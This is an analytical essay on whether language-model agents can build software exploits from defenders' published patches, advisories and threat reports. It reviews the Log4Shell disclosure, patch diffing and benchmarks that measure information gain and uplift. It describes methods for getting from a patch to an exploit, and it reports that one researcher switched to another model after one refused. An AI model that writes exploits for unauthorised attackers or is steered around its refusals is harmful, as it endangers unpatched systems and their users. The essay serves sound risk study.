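# Language models as attackers that learn from published security writing

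## What defenders publish and how human attackers have used it

Computer security depends on a large public literature that defenders write for one another. When programmers fix a flaw, they publish a changed version of the program, called a patch, and usually a notice, called an advisory, that explains who should install the patch and why. Security firms publish threat reports on attacks they have seen and detection rules that help other people's systems recognise those attacks. Researchers publish papers on new defences. Most of this defensive writing is free for anyone to read, including attackers.

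Language models can now read what defenders publish too. A language model is a program that learns how text tends to continue from a very large body of text, which lets it answer questions and write code. Its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so it can use facts about a later flaw only if someone gives it a document containing them or it looks one up. On its own, a model only produces text. Developers make it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can act, see the result and try again. How close such an agent could get to a working attack by using defensive writing depends partly on what the writing contains and partly on how much human attackers have always had to add to it.

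A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. Researchers often show that a vulnerability is real by writing a proof of concept. This is an input that triggers the flaw, perhaps by crashing the program, but does not give control of it. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. People in the field do not always distinguish proofs of concept from exploits, which has caused at least one argument about what a machine had achieved.

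A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Once the flaw is public, and usually patched, it becomes an N-day, which is still dangerous on systems that have not been updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. During this gap, attackers can compare the software before and after the fix to infer what was repaired, a practice called patch diffing. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days and argues that they are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows attackers where to find the bug.

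### The public life of one flaw

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In late 2021 it turned out to contain a vulnerability, soon nicknamed Log4Shell. An attacker who could get a system to log a message of their choosing could run their own code on that system. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructs the disclosure almost day by day.

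On 24 November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately emailed the foundation a description of the problem, a pointer to the vulnerable code, a proof of concept and screenshots. The report was meant only for the maintainers because it contained nearly everything an attacker would need to know. The usual protection is an embargo, an agreement to keep the details private until a fix is ready. The foundation judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j, and began writing a patch as fast as it could.

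Log4j is open source, so the maintainers did that work in public. On 29 and 30 November they opened two pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers can inspect and discuss. The title of one named the feature at fault and the kind of access the change would restrict. The maintainers committed the fix on 5 December and tagged a release candidate, a near-final version for testing, the next day. These texts were meant for fellow developers, but an attacker watching the project could have learned from them where the flaw was and roughly what kind it was before ordinary users had an advisory or a finished upgrade.

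On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted a warning on WeChat with a partly blacked-out screenshot of a proof-of-concept exploit. The post analysed the release candidate, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to guess, though it could not verify, that the company or someone connected with it had found the vulnerability there. Working code was on GitHub the same day, according to a timeline from the US health department, HHS. A published proof of concept helps defenders check whether their systems are open to attack, but it also saves attackers from having to work out how to trigger the flaw.

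The foundation brought its release forward and published the upgrade and an advisory on 10 December. In a few sentences, the advisory, Goers's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), listed the affected versions, the faulty feature, what an attacker had to control and what they would gain, and a setting for administrators who could not upgrade at once. Administrators need all these facts, and so do attackers deciding which systems to look for. CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw's number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public register of known flaws. Each number has a short CVE description. The description in MITRE's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021) contains much the same information as the advisory, in a form that security software can match against an inventory. US government analysts then scored the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity,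 because it was easy to exploit and required neither privileges on the system nor any action by a user. Defenders use such scores to decide what to patch first, and attackers can use them to choose which flaws to exploit.

One technology company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after publication. Five days later, the network company Cloudflare counted 400 exploitation attempts a second. Much of this activity came from researchers, and defenders struggled to tell their scans from attacks. The Board found only one episode of exploitation before 9 December. It took place over two days from 1 December, and the company that observed it thought it was consistent with someone testing the Alibaba engineer's proof of concept.

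Threat reports followed within hours and continued for months. Cisco's researchers described a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) using the flaw, and Check Point's described state-backed attackers doing the same. People on Twitter shared variants of the attack and ways to bypass filters so that responders could adjust. Such writing is meant for people who have to recognise an intrusion in progress. By then an attacker no longer needs to learn where the flaw is, but can learn from the reports which products others have broken into through it, what they did once inside, and which traces defenders have learned to look for. The attention also led more researchers to examine the code, and they reported four more vulnerabilities in Log4j by the end of the year.

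The Board was somewhat surprised to find that exploitation had stayed below what many experts predicted. It treated this finding as tentative because nobody collects reliable figures on exploitation.

### An old habit

Defenders study patches to find the flaws they fix as routinely as criminals do. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from the small firm Errata Security, recalls the bug behind Blaster, a Windows worm of 2003. The bug's discoverers refused to publish any details, which the post's author needed to write an attack signature for a commercial intrusion-prevention product. He and his colleagues compared the patched and unpatched versions, built their own proof of concept and wrote the signature from that. By 2008, he reckoned, many security companies regularly analysed patches this way, as did criminal groups in China and Eastern Europe, and for a major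 flaw somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch. This was an estimate rather than a measurement, but he based it on experience, as his own firm did such work a couple of times a month.

The same method produced the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment that let attackers steal the tokens of logged-in users. Researchers at the security firm Assetnote wanted a check for their own customers. *Citrix Bleed* (2023) describes how they started from two phrases in the maker's bulletin and a severity score that seemed oddly high for the type of flaw, then diffed the patch.

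Direct evidence of criminals reading advisories is harder to find. In 2025, a leaker published some, in about 200,000 internal chat messages from the ransomware gang Black Basta, covering September 2023 to September 2024. The messages mention 62 different CVE numbers, SecurityWeek reported, and attackers are known to have exploited 53 of those flaws. The vulnerability-data firm VulnCheck compared dates and found that members discussed flaws in about a dozen products within days of new advisories. In three cases, they discussed a flaw before its CVE entry appeared, though the maker's own advisory had already listed the number. The chats show what the gang was reading, but not how much the reading contributed to its success.

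### Automating one step in 2008

In 2008, long before language models, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, gave the first public demonstration that a machine could do part of this work. Given a vulnerable program *P* and its patched version *P′*, their method searches for an input *x* that is unsafe for *P* and safe for *P′*. It relies on the fact that when a program accepts input it should have refused, programmers usually fix the flaw by adding a check. The check shows where the flaw is, and any input that fails it probably breaks the old version.

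Their running example is a program that adds 2 or 3 to a number supplied by the user and reserves that much memory. If the sum exceeds the largest value the program can store, it wraps around to a tiny number, and the program reserves far too little memory. The patch adds one line that rejects any input whose sum is no larger than the input, so anyone who reads that line can tell which inputs trigger the bug.

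The system went through four stages:

1. An existing tool compared the two versions and listed the new checks.
2. The system translated the path to a check, and the condition for failing it, into a logical formula.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, produced a candidate input.
4. The researchers ran the candidate on the old version under a monitor, or inspected the result by hand, to confirm that it did harm.

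They tried this on five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for each, taking from under thirty seconds to a little over six minutes, including the time to compare the patched and unpatched versions. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five. It took about a day for 80 percent of the machines using Windows Update just to check for a new patch. They concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has a patch also has an exploit. Among other remedies, they suggested sending out patches encrypted and later releasing the key to everyone at once.

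The method had considerable limits. It could not handle a patch that enlarged a memory buffer without adding a check. In the paper, "exploit" means any unsafe input, which is closer to a proof of concept. Three of the five results at first only crashed or disabled the software, and the researchers gained control by repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to be suitable. The fourth froze the machine, and the fifth read files it should not have. For several of the results, the researchers also had to start by recording the program as it processed an ordinary input they had chosen.

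Errata Security was unimpressed by the paper. Its post divides the route from patch to exploit into five steps: find the difference, work out which inputs trigger the changed code, build a file or network message that reaches it, turn the bug into control of the machine, and adapt the result to different versions of the target. The post's author thought the paper had automated the second step, which seldom took a person more than a couple of minutes, while the third was the hardest and the fourth could take days. This is a little harsh, because two of the paper's five results were a complete network message and a complete web request that worked remotely. But he was right on the main point, and the skilled work that remained kept the number of capable attackers down. He also thought readers should already be very scared, because people could produce exploits so quickly without the tool. SANS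 Internet Storm Center's *The Patch Window is Gone*, a note on the same paper, recalls an earlier talk in which the time between patch and exploit had fallen to a few days.

### How long human attackers took

Xiao and colleagues use two often-cited cases as a baseline for their own tests, in which a model built some exploits from patches within hours. The WannaCry ransomware worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix, and the public exploit for Citrix Bleed appeared about two weeks after Citrix's bulletin. Neither interval cleanly measures how long it takes to turn a patch into an attack. WannaCry's makers relied on an attack tool that the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017, so they did not spend the 59 days working from the patch. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions for CitrixBleed (CVE-2023-4966)* dates the bulletin to 10 October and Assetnote's proof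 of concept to 23 October, but somebody had been exploiting the flaw as a zero-day since August. More attackers followed once the exploit was public. Monitoring firms noticed attempts within about a day, and two ransomware groups had joined in by mid-November, when some 10,400 servers were still vulnerable.

Xiao and colleagues misreport one of the larger samples. They write that in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit, but Mandiant's percentages imply that about 16 were exploited within a month and nine later. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019, of which attackers first exploited 42 percent, or about 25, after the patch. It gives 12 percent as exploited within a week of the patch and another 15 percent within a month. Its remark that "more than a quarter" fell within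 the month implies that these are shares of all 60. Human attackers were therefore quicker than Xiao and colleagues' figure suggests, and the true times may be shorter still, because the analysts could only date exploitation from the first reported attack.

Later editions of Mandiant's series show the average time to exploitation falling from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 and then to 32 in 2021–22, according to figures that the security firm Duo collected. Information Security Buzz reported a further fall to five days in 2023. That last drop was probably less dramatic than it looks, because the average, by Duo's account, includes exploitation before disclosure as well as after, and zero-days made up a growing share of the cases. Among the N-days of 2023, CPO Magazine reports that 12 percent were exploited within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. The other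 44 percent took longer than a month, in the last year before language models could plausibly have had much effect on the speed of exploitation.

The evidence is mixed on whether publishing a proof of concept speeds up attacks. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws that attackers appear to have exploited within two days of the release of proof-of-concept or exploit code. But Mandiant's analysts found no consistent link in the 2023 data between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports Mandiant's count that 72 percent of that year's flaws with public code had no known exploitation. Attackers pass over most of the flaws they could use because they have limited time and a flaw has to be worth the work.

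Defenders have become slower to fix flaws that attackers are already known to exploit. The median time to fix one was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and only 26 percent were ever fully patched, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as cited in a security vendor's article in The Hacker News.

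## The threat model and the argument behind it

Human attackers have needed skill, and often weeks, to turn writing meant for defenders into attacks. Whether a language model changes this depends on what we assume about the attacker, the documents and the result. Security researchers call a statement of these assumptions a threat model.

The attacker is a person or group who runs a model as an agent against systems they have no right to enter. Their skill may range from almost none to professional, and they have a model that will do the work. Commercial models often refuse to write attacks, but an attacker can try another. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, wanted to see whether an agent could find a flaw from a hint. Claude Fable refused, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to the blogger Willison (2026).

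The attacker may use anything that defenders have published, including proofs of concept meant for testing one's own systems and public code changes that fix a flaw, even if nobody has labelled them as security fixes. It may not use private reports, stolen documents or leaked attack tools. In spring 2026, Linux kernel developers publicly fixed a flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag while keeping its significance under embargo. Somebody noticed the change, worked out its significance and published it. Jericho (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that kernel flaws affect too many vendors for a fully coordinated release to be possible.

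The target is either a system that still has the flaw or a network whose owners rely on the defences the documents describe. In most experiments, the target is a copy of the vulnerable program on an isolated machine.

An attack fully succeeds when the attacker gets something they wanted from a real target. Experiments usually stop earlier, and the stopping point affects the result considerably. Xiao and colleagues first tested whether a model could write an input that crashed the old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine but not the patched one. They then tested whether it could write an exploit that read a secret file that a web page's code can't normally access. Their best model produced the crash for 14 of 18 patches and the exploit for eight.

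Even the crash test is inexact. *CyberGym* (2025), a set of 1,507 tasks built from past flaws, also accepts any input that crashes the old version and not the new one. But *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two versions may differ by more than the fix. An input can therefore pass by triggering some other flaw that an unrelated change happened to remove.

### Training and run-time reading

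A model can get knowledge from a document through training or at run time, when someone supplies the document or the agent looks it up. Training is too slow for most attacks on new N-days. One contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) estimated that new data takes about six months to reach the large public models, but doubted the delay would stay that long. Even a delay much shorter than this one person's estimate would put the model behind human attackers, who often exploit an N-day within a month of the patch, as Mandiant's figures showed.

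An attacker can choose what an existing model learns by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected texts. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes fine-tuning a compact model on vulnerability and exploit data after cleaning up the scattered raw records. The attacker still has to gather the material and pay for the training.

An agent can read a document at run time without being trained on it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security agents, describes several ways to do this. The agent can put the whole document into its prompt (the text the model works from) or search a store of documents for relevant passages. Agents can also keep notes on which attempts failed, and some carry these notes into later sessions.

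Keeping a document out of the training data does not prevent a model from using it at run time. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from a training set and trained small models on it from scratch. The models lacked that knowledge and resisted acquiring it even when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text. Yet they could use the same information when it was in the prompt. Answering biology questions is easier than writing an exploit, so the result only partly applies here, but it suggests that leaving advisories out of training would not solve the problem.

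Experimenters have to separate what a model remembers from what it learns from a document, because a model that remembers a flaw will do well even without the document. To do this, they usually test on flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. *CyberGym* compared four models' success rates on flaws from before and after their cutoffs and found no statistically significant difference. But the later groups were small, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect of memory. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 9.7 percent of the earlier tasks and 5.6 percent (eight of 142) of the later ones.

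### Information gain and uplift

Two quantities are easy to confuse. In the formulas below, P means probability and the vertical bar means "given".

Information gain = P(success | attacker, document) − P(success | attacker, no document)

Uplift = P(success | human, model, public sources) − P(success | human, public sources)

Information gain compares the same attacker's results when the document changes. The attacker can be a model, a person or both together, and must have the same budget of time, money and attempts each time. Uplift compares a person's results with and without a model, using the same documents.

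The following numbers are invented. They show the chance that each attacker writes a working exploit for one flaw within a week.

| Attacker | Without the patch | With the patch | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Expert | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Expert with the model | 14% | 94% | 80 points |
| Beginner | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Beginner with the model | 5% | 62% | 57 points |

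The patch is public, so uplift is the difference between a person's chance of success with and without the model, both taken from the "with the patch" column. The model gains 55 points from the patch when it works alone, but the model raises the expert's chance by only 4 points, from 90 to 94 percent, because the expert could already read patches. It raises the beginner's chance by 60 points. The patch barely helps a beginner who lacks the model but adds 57 points to the chance of one who has it, and this change is what worries people about publication.

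High uplift does not always make publication dangerous. Suppose the beginner with the model could succeed 58 percent of the time without the patch. The uplift would still be 60 points, but the patch would add only 4, so withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

Information gain also depends on what else the attacker has. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two models, both now well behind the best, increasing amounts of public information about 100 web flaws. With only a description, each model produced a working proof of concept for 8 percent of the flaws. Adding the patch raised this to 13 percent for GPT-4o and 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Adding the full source files that the patch changed raised the rates to 21 and 34 percent. This last increase is harder to credit to defenders' writing,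 because the code was already public and the patch only showed which files mattered. Every condition included the description, so the figures do not show how much the description itself helped.

AI developers use uplift in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy whose threshold for computer attacks is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled person. Researchers would measure this uplift with a controlled trial comparing a group that has the model with one that does not. The policy does not specify how large a difference would count as material.

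The formula covers only the chance that an attack succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this efficacy uplift, and distinguishes it from volume uplift (the ability to launch more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger and better defended victims). The expert in the table gets little efficacy uplift but might still attack many more systems if the model saves them several days per attack.

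### Which attacks count as learning

Here, an attacker learns from defensive writing if the document makes the attack more likely to succeed and the attacker has to work out something the document does not contain. Five kinds of attack show what this definition includes and excludes.

Running a published exploit is copying rather than learning, although having the exploit can make a very large difference. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) examined CTFSOLVER, an agent system whose knowledge base included a proof of concept for a flaw from 2021. The system broke into the test target every time, almost regardless of which model it used. Without the knowledge base, it either did not recognise the flaw or recognised it but could not exploit it. A person with the same code could often run it too, so the model probably adds little unless the exploit needs adapting.

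Writing an exploit from a patch is the clearest case of learning, because the patch shows only the repair. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 21 Windows flaws disclosed after their models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered the answers. They supplied only what was public on the day of each patch, or what anyone could derive from it with standard tools: the old and new program files, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. They did not test the models without the patch, so the results show that models can do this work but not how much the patch contributed.

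Finding a flaw from a rumour counts as learning from defenders if the rumour comes from something they published, such as the title of a proposed fix. Madhavapeddy repaired a flaw in an OCaml web library that let a request reach files outside the folder meant for visitors. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his report that his agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". DeepSeek V4 Pro took less than a minute, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

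About ten minutes after he posted the fix online for discussion, his own website began receiving attempts at the same trick. These attempts followed a public patch rather than a rumour, and they may not have come from a language model, because automated scanners routinely send such requests to web servers. To measure how much the hint helped, one would have to run the same agent on the same code without it.

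Hints probably have to be more precise for harder flaws. *Needles and haystacks*, by the security company Semgrep, tested several models on a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. None found it when given the whole file. They came closer when given only the function that contained it, but still did not identify it reliably.

A model that recalls an exploit from training learns nothing new during the attack. If the original text was meant for defenders, the model did learn from defensive writing, but supplying the document again would add little, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the document was unimportant. Recall can also make a system look better at working out exploits than it is. *AXE* (2026) raises this problem with PenForge, an earlier system tested on flaws that were disclosed before its model's training cutoff.

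A model can also learn from a threat report by imitating a technique it describes, even if no vulnerability is involved. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a report by their own company, Trend Micro, on the tools of the espionage group Earth Alux. The model wrote code that resembled the group's malware as far as the report described it, but someone with technical skill would still have had to turn the code into a working tool. The researchers did not ask the model for similar malware without the report, so the experiment does not measure information gain. They also note that members of the ransomware gang Conti discussed security companies' posts in leaked messages, which shows that criminals read such posts.

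### The argument in five premises

The worry about publication rests on an argument that predates capable language models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research would help attackers more than defenders. They proposed that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Language models could change who falls in this zone. People who could not have exploited a flaw revealed by a patch may now be able to, while attackers whose models find the flaw unaided no longer need the patch.

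For models to have made publication more dangerous on balance, five things have to be true:

1. Defensive writing holds information that is useful for attack.
2. Models can extract this information.
3. The ability to extract it was scarce among human attackers.
4. The remaining steps of an attack do not cancel the gain.
5. Defenders do not gain as much in the same time.

The first two premises together amount to the claim that models have high information gain. This produces uplift only if it is scarce among humans, and the last two premises connect uplift to harm.

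A strong enough model might find the flaw without any document, which would undermine the first premise. One contributor to the Openwall mailing list (2026) argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, since anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar result. Another had objected a couple of weeks earlier that public models are slow and expensive, so rediscovery is not trivial. Settling this would require running the same agent on the same recent flaws, at the same cost, with and without the documents. In *CyberGym*, an agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5 percent of flaws when given no description of them, but that was a 2025 model, and a current one could do much better.

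Doubts about extraction concern how much the experimenters help the agent. Zhao and colleagues spent over 600 hours reproducing their 100 flaws, which meant installing the right version of each program and its dependencies. An attacker's agent would have to do much of that work itself, and might fail at it even if it understood the patch. A better test would give the agent only the document, use flaws from after the model's training cutoff, and make the agent build its own copy of the target.

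Xiao and colleagues say a shortage of reverse engineers had held back exploit development more than any other step of an N-day attack. Yet human attackers sometimes needed no more than a day for that step, and they seem to have ignored most flaws with public exploit code, so many may have lacked time or worthwhile targets rather than exploits. If skill was the limit, less skilled groups should start exploiting new flaws soon after the patch as models spread, including difficult flaws that attackers used to ignore. If the same groups keep attacking the same few products, something else was probably the limit.

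An exploit is only part of an attack. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides attacks on computer systems into seven steps, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources. If these steps still need an expert, a beginner with a working exploit may get no further than before, and a model could help much less with a whole campaign than with the exploit alone. Trials in which people with and without a model attack a defended network from start to finish would test this.

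Defenders can use the same documents and models, and they have a large advantage because a fix can remove a flaw for good. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, and Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that defenders could "finally find them all". Shevlane and Dafoe also thought that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, because patches are usually easy to make and distribute.

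But defenders benefit only once the fix is installed, and that can take longer than writing an exploit. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, a managed update service they consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's enrolled devices and does not force a restart until day 11. Maintainers can also fall behind. The file-transfer project rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, according to comments by its maintainer that Willison quotes. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking into. Meanwhile, the wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks. Deciding the fifth premise would require comparing, for the same flaws, how long attackers with models need to produce a working exploit and how long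 most affected systems take to receive the fix.

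## What models gain from descriptions, hints and reports

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment that directly measures the information gain from a CVE description. They call N-days "one-day" vulnerabilities.

### The first measurement

The researchers collected 15 flaws in open-source software that they could rebuild on isolated machines. Fourteen were in the CVE catalogue and affected websites, Python packages and container software. The fifteenth was a database attack from an academic paper, a form of which had cost a cryptocurrency exchange $50 million. Their agent was GPT-4 with 91 lines of code that gave it a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and web search. It had five attempts at each flaw, and they counted it as successful if at least one attempt worked.

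The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws with the descriptions and only one without them. Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none, even with the descriptions.

Information gain = 13/15 − 1/15 = 12/15 = 80 percentage points

Fifteen flaws is a small sample. An exact 95 percent interval, the range of underlying success rates that could reasonably have produced a given count, runs from about 60 to 98 percent for 13 of 15 and from about 0 to 32 percent for one of 15. The bottom of the first range is still about 28 points above the top of the second, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gain. But the intervals assume that the flaws were a random sample, and the researchers had dropped every flaw they could not reproduce, which probably left them with the simpler ones.

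The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff (82 percent, with an interval of about 48 to 98 percent), so memory does not explain the result either.

The researchers concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Their own figures suggest something less tidy. Without the descriptions, the agent correctly identified the flaw in a third of cases, which is five of 15, but exploited only one of the five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four of them, given how well it did with the descriptions. So the description, or something it led to, must also have helped with the exploit itself. (The paper also says the agent identified 55.6 percent of the flaws disclosed after the cutoff. That can't be a share of 11. It equals five of nine, and the paper does not explain the nine.)

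Some of the gap came from a weakness in the agent. The agent averaged 21.3 actions without the description and 24.3 with it, but it tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it rather than go back and try another.

With descriptions, each attempt cost $3.52 on average and 40 percent succeeded, so an exploit cost about $8.80. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25, roughly guessing that the work would take half an hour. They gave no such figure for the agent without descriptions. It exploited only one of the 15 flaws, succeeding in between one and five of 75 attempts, so at the same price per attempt an exploit would cost between $53 and $264. Even this range may be too low for the unaided agent, because it never exploited the other 14 flaws and more attempts might not have changed that.

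### Was the agent copying?

The main criticism came within days from the security researcher Chris Rohlf. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. They were simple, mostly a few lines of code, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Since the agent could search the web, he thought it had probably found these exploits and run them. If so, the description served mainly as a search term. The 80 points would still be a real gain from information, but much of it would come from the published exploits, which the agent would have copied rather than learned from.

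Rohlf suggested that a fairer test would supply the description but block web access. He tried this by hand on one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. One failure by a chat model does not show what an agent with five attempts would have done. He also pointed out that outsiders could not check what happened because the researchers had not released their prompts or the agent's code and output. They had withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* fits Rohlf's reading despite its headline, since it reports that GPT-4 needed the full description and further information from the links in it.

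In a reply on the Dailydave security mailing list, *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, Koshy (2024) argued that what matters is how fast vulnerabilities are exploited compared with how fast they are patched, and that defenders were losing. This is a fair point for someone running an unpatched server, who is no better off if the attacker copied the exploit rather than working it out. But the argument does not support the claim that GPT-4 could work out an exploit from a description, and Koshy called it "probably an independent issue".

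Rohlf's objection still holds for GPT-4, but no longer for models in general. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes giving two agents a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. No exploit for it existed, so the agents had to develop their own by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. They solved most of his challenges in under an hour each. The 2024 experiment showed how to measure information gain, but its results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a model that is several generations old.

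### Larger tests with mixed answers

In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 40 flaws in free web software, all rated critical and published in May and June 2024. In their "one-day" setting, the agent received the official description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it received only the application's address and a list of eight goals, such as reading a secret file or logging in as the administrator. Reaching any one goal counted as a success. Three agent systems built on GPT-4o had five attempts at each target.

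According to the results section, the best success rates were 13 percent without the description and 25 percent with it, or about five and ten of the 40. That would be a modest gain, and the intervals around the two figures overlap. But the introduction contradicts this by giving 13 percent as the best rate with the description. The results section also reports that AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, had the highest success rate over five attempts and did better without the description than with it. If that is right, the top score should be from the zero-day setting, where agents get no description, and the labels may have been swapped somewhere in the paper. Either way, I would not rely on the paper for the size of the gain.

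The researchers found an explanation for AutoGPT's odd result in its logs. Without a description to follow, it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue. In one payroll program, the description pointed to an inner page, while the login form had a simpler flaw of the same kind. Either flaw would serve an attacker who only wants to get in. A description can therefore slow an agent down by sending it after a harder flaw, and the measured gain depends on whether success means exploiting the described flaw or breaking into the target by any route.

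With the descriptions, the average cost per task stayed the same for one system and rose by 10 to 20 cents for the other two. The researchers attributed the increase to agents exploring in more depth when they had information to work from. AutoGPT's average time fell from about an hour to under five minutes, but another system became slightly slower. These averages include failed attempts, so a short run may only mean that the agent stopped early.

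*CyberGym* has far more flaws and four levels of information. At level 0 the agent gets only the vulnerable code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds a trace showing where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch and the patched code. Adding the description raised the share of flaws that an agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced from 3.5 percent to 9.4 percent, and the agent did better again at levels 2 and 3.

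The description seems to help much less with recent flaws. Of the 142 disclosed after GPT-4.1's cutoff, the agent reproduced five without the description and eight with it, a gain of about two percentage points. For older flaws, the description raised the rate from about 3.5 to 9.7 percent, a gain of about six points. The difference between these gains could be due to chance, since the counts are low, or part of the gain on older flaws could have come from memory.

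The test's design probably exaggerates the gain as well. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' own notes on each fix, and the researchers removed flaws whose notes were too vague, so the descriptions are probably more helpful than many CVE entries. At level 0, an agent that crashed the program through a different flaw usually got no credit. The crash trace at levels 2 and 3 comes from a working proof of concept, which an attacker starting from a patch would not have. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic because the higher levels leak parts of the solution. That is true for a developer checking a bug report, but an attacker in the patch gap has the patch and so is closer to level 3 without the trace.

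GPT-5 achieved the best score in the original *CyberGym* experiments, 22.0 percent at level 1 on a sample of 300 tasks. Agents have since improved a good deal. The benchmark's makers now recommend ten tasks as a representative subset, and the best agents solve some of them most of the time. But without a matching result at level 0, a higher score at level 1 does not show whether the description matters more or less than before.

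*AgentCyberRange* (2026) borrows the idea of levels for attacks on websites and whole networks. In its web tasks, the agent learns which pages contain flaws at one level, and at the next it also gets knowledge close to that of a published N-day. These levels separate knowing where a flaw is from knowing what it is, while *CyberGym*'s descriptions combine the two.

### Which sources help most

Defenders usually describe the same flaw in several places, and *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the Cisco study mentioned earlier for its fine-tuning, is the only one of these tests to vary the sources. The Cisco researchers gave 17 models six combinations of public information:

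| Level | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | CVE description |
| 2 | Description and CVE number |
| 3 | Level 2 plus details from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) |
| 4 | Level 2 plus the GitHub security advisory |
| 5 | Level 2 plus both |
| 6 | Level 5 plus related material from GitHub |

Of the 68 flaws in the test set, 46 let an attacker run code on the target and 22 let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Every model improved with more information. The large gain came between levels 2 and 3, when the models received the NVD details, and scores then levelled off.

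The sources may mostly repeat one another, so that a second good account of a flaw adds little to the first. Code may add more. In the web experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models that already had the description succeeded more often when given the patch, and more often still when given the full source files. The Cisco researchers report no comparable jump from adding the CVE number alone, which is weak evidence that the models were not simply using the number to recall an exploit they had read in training.

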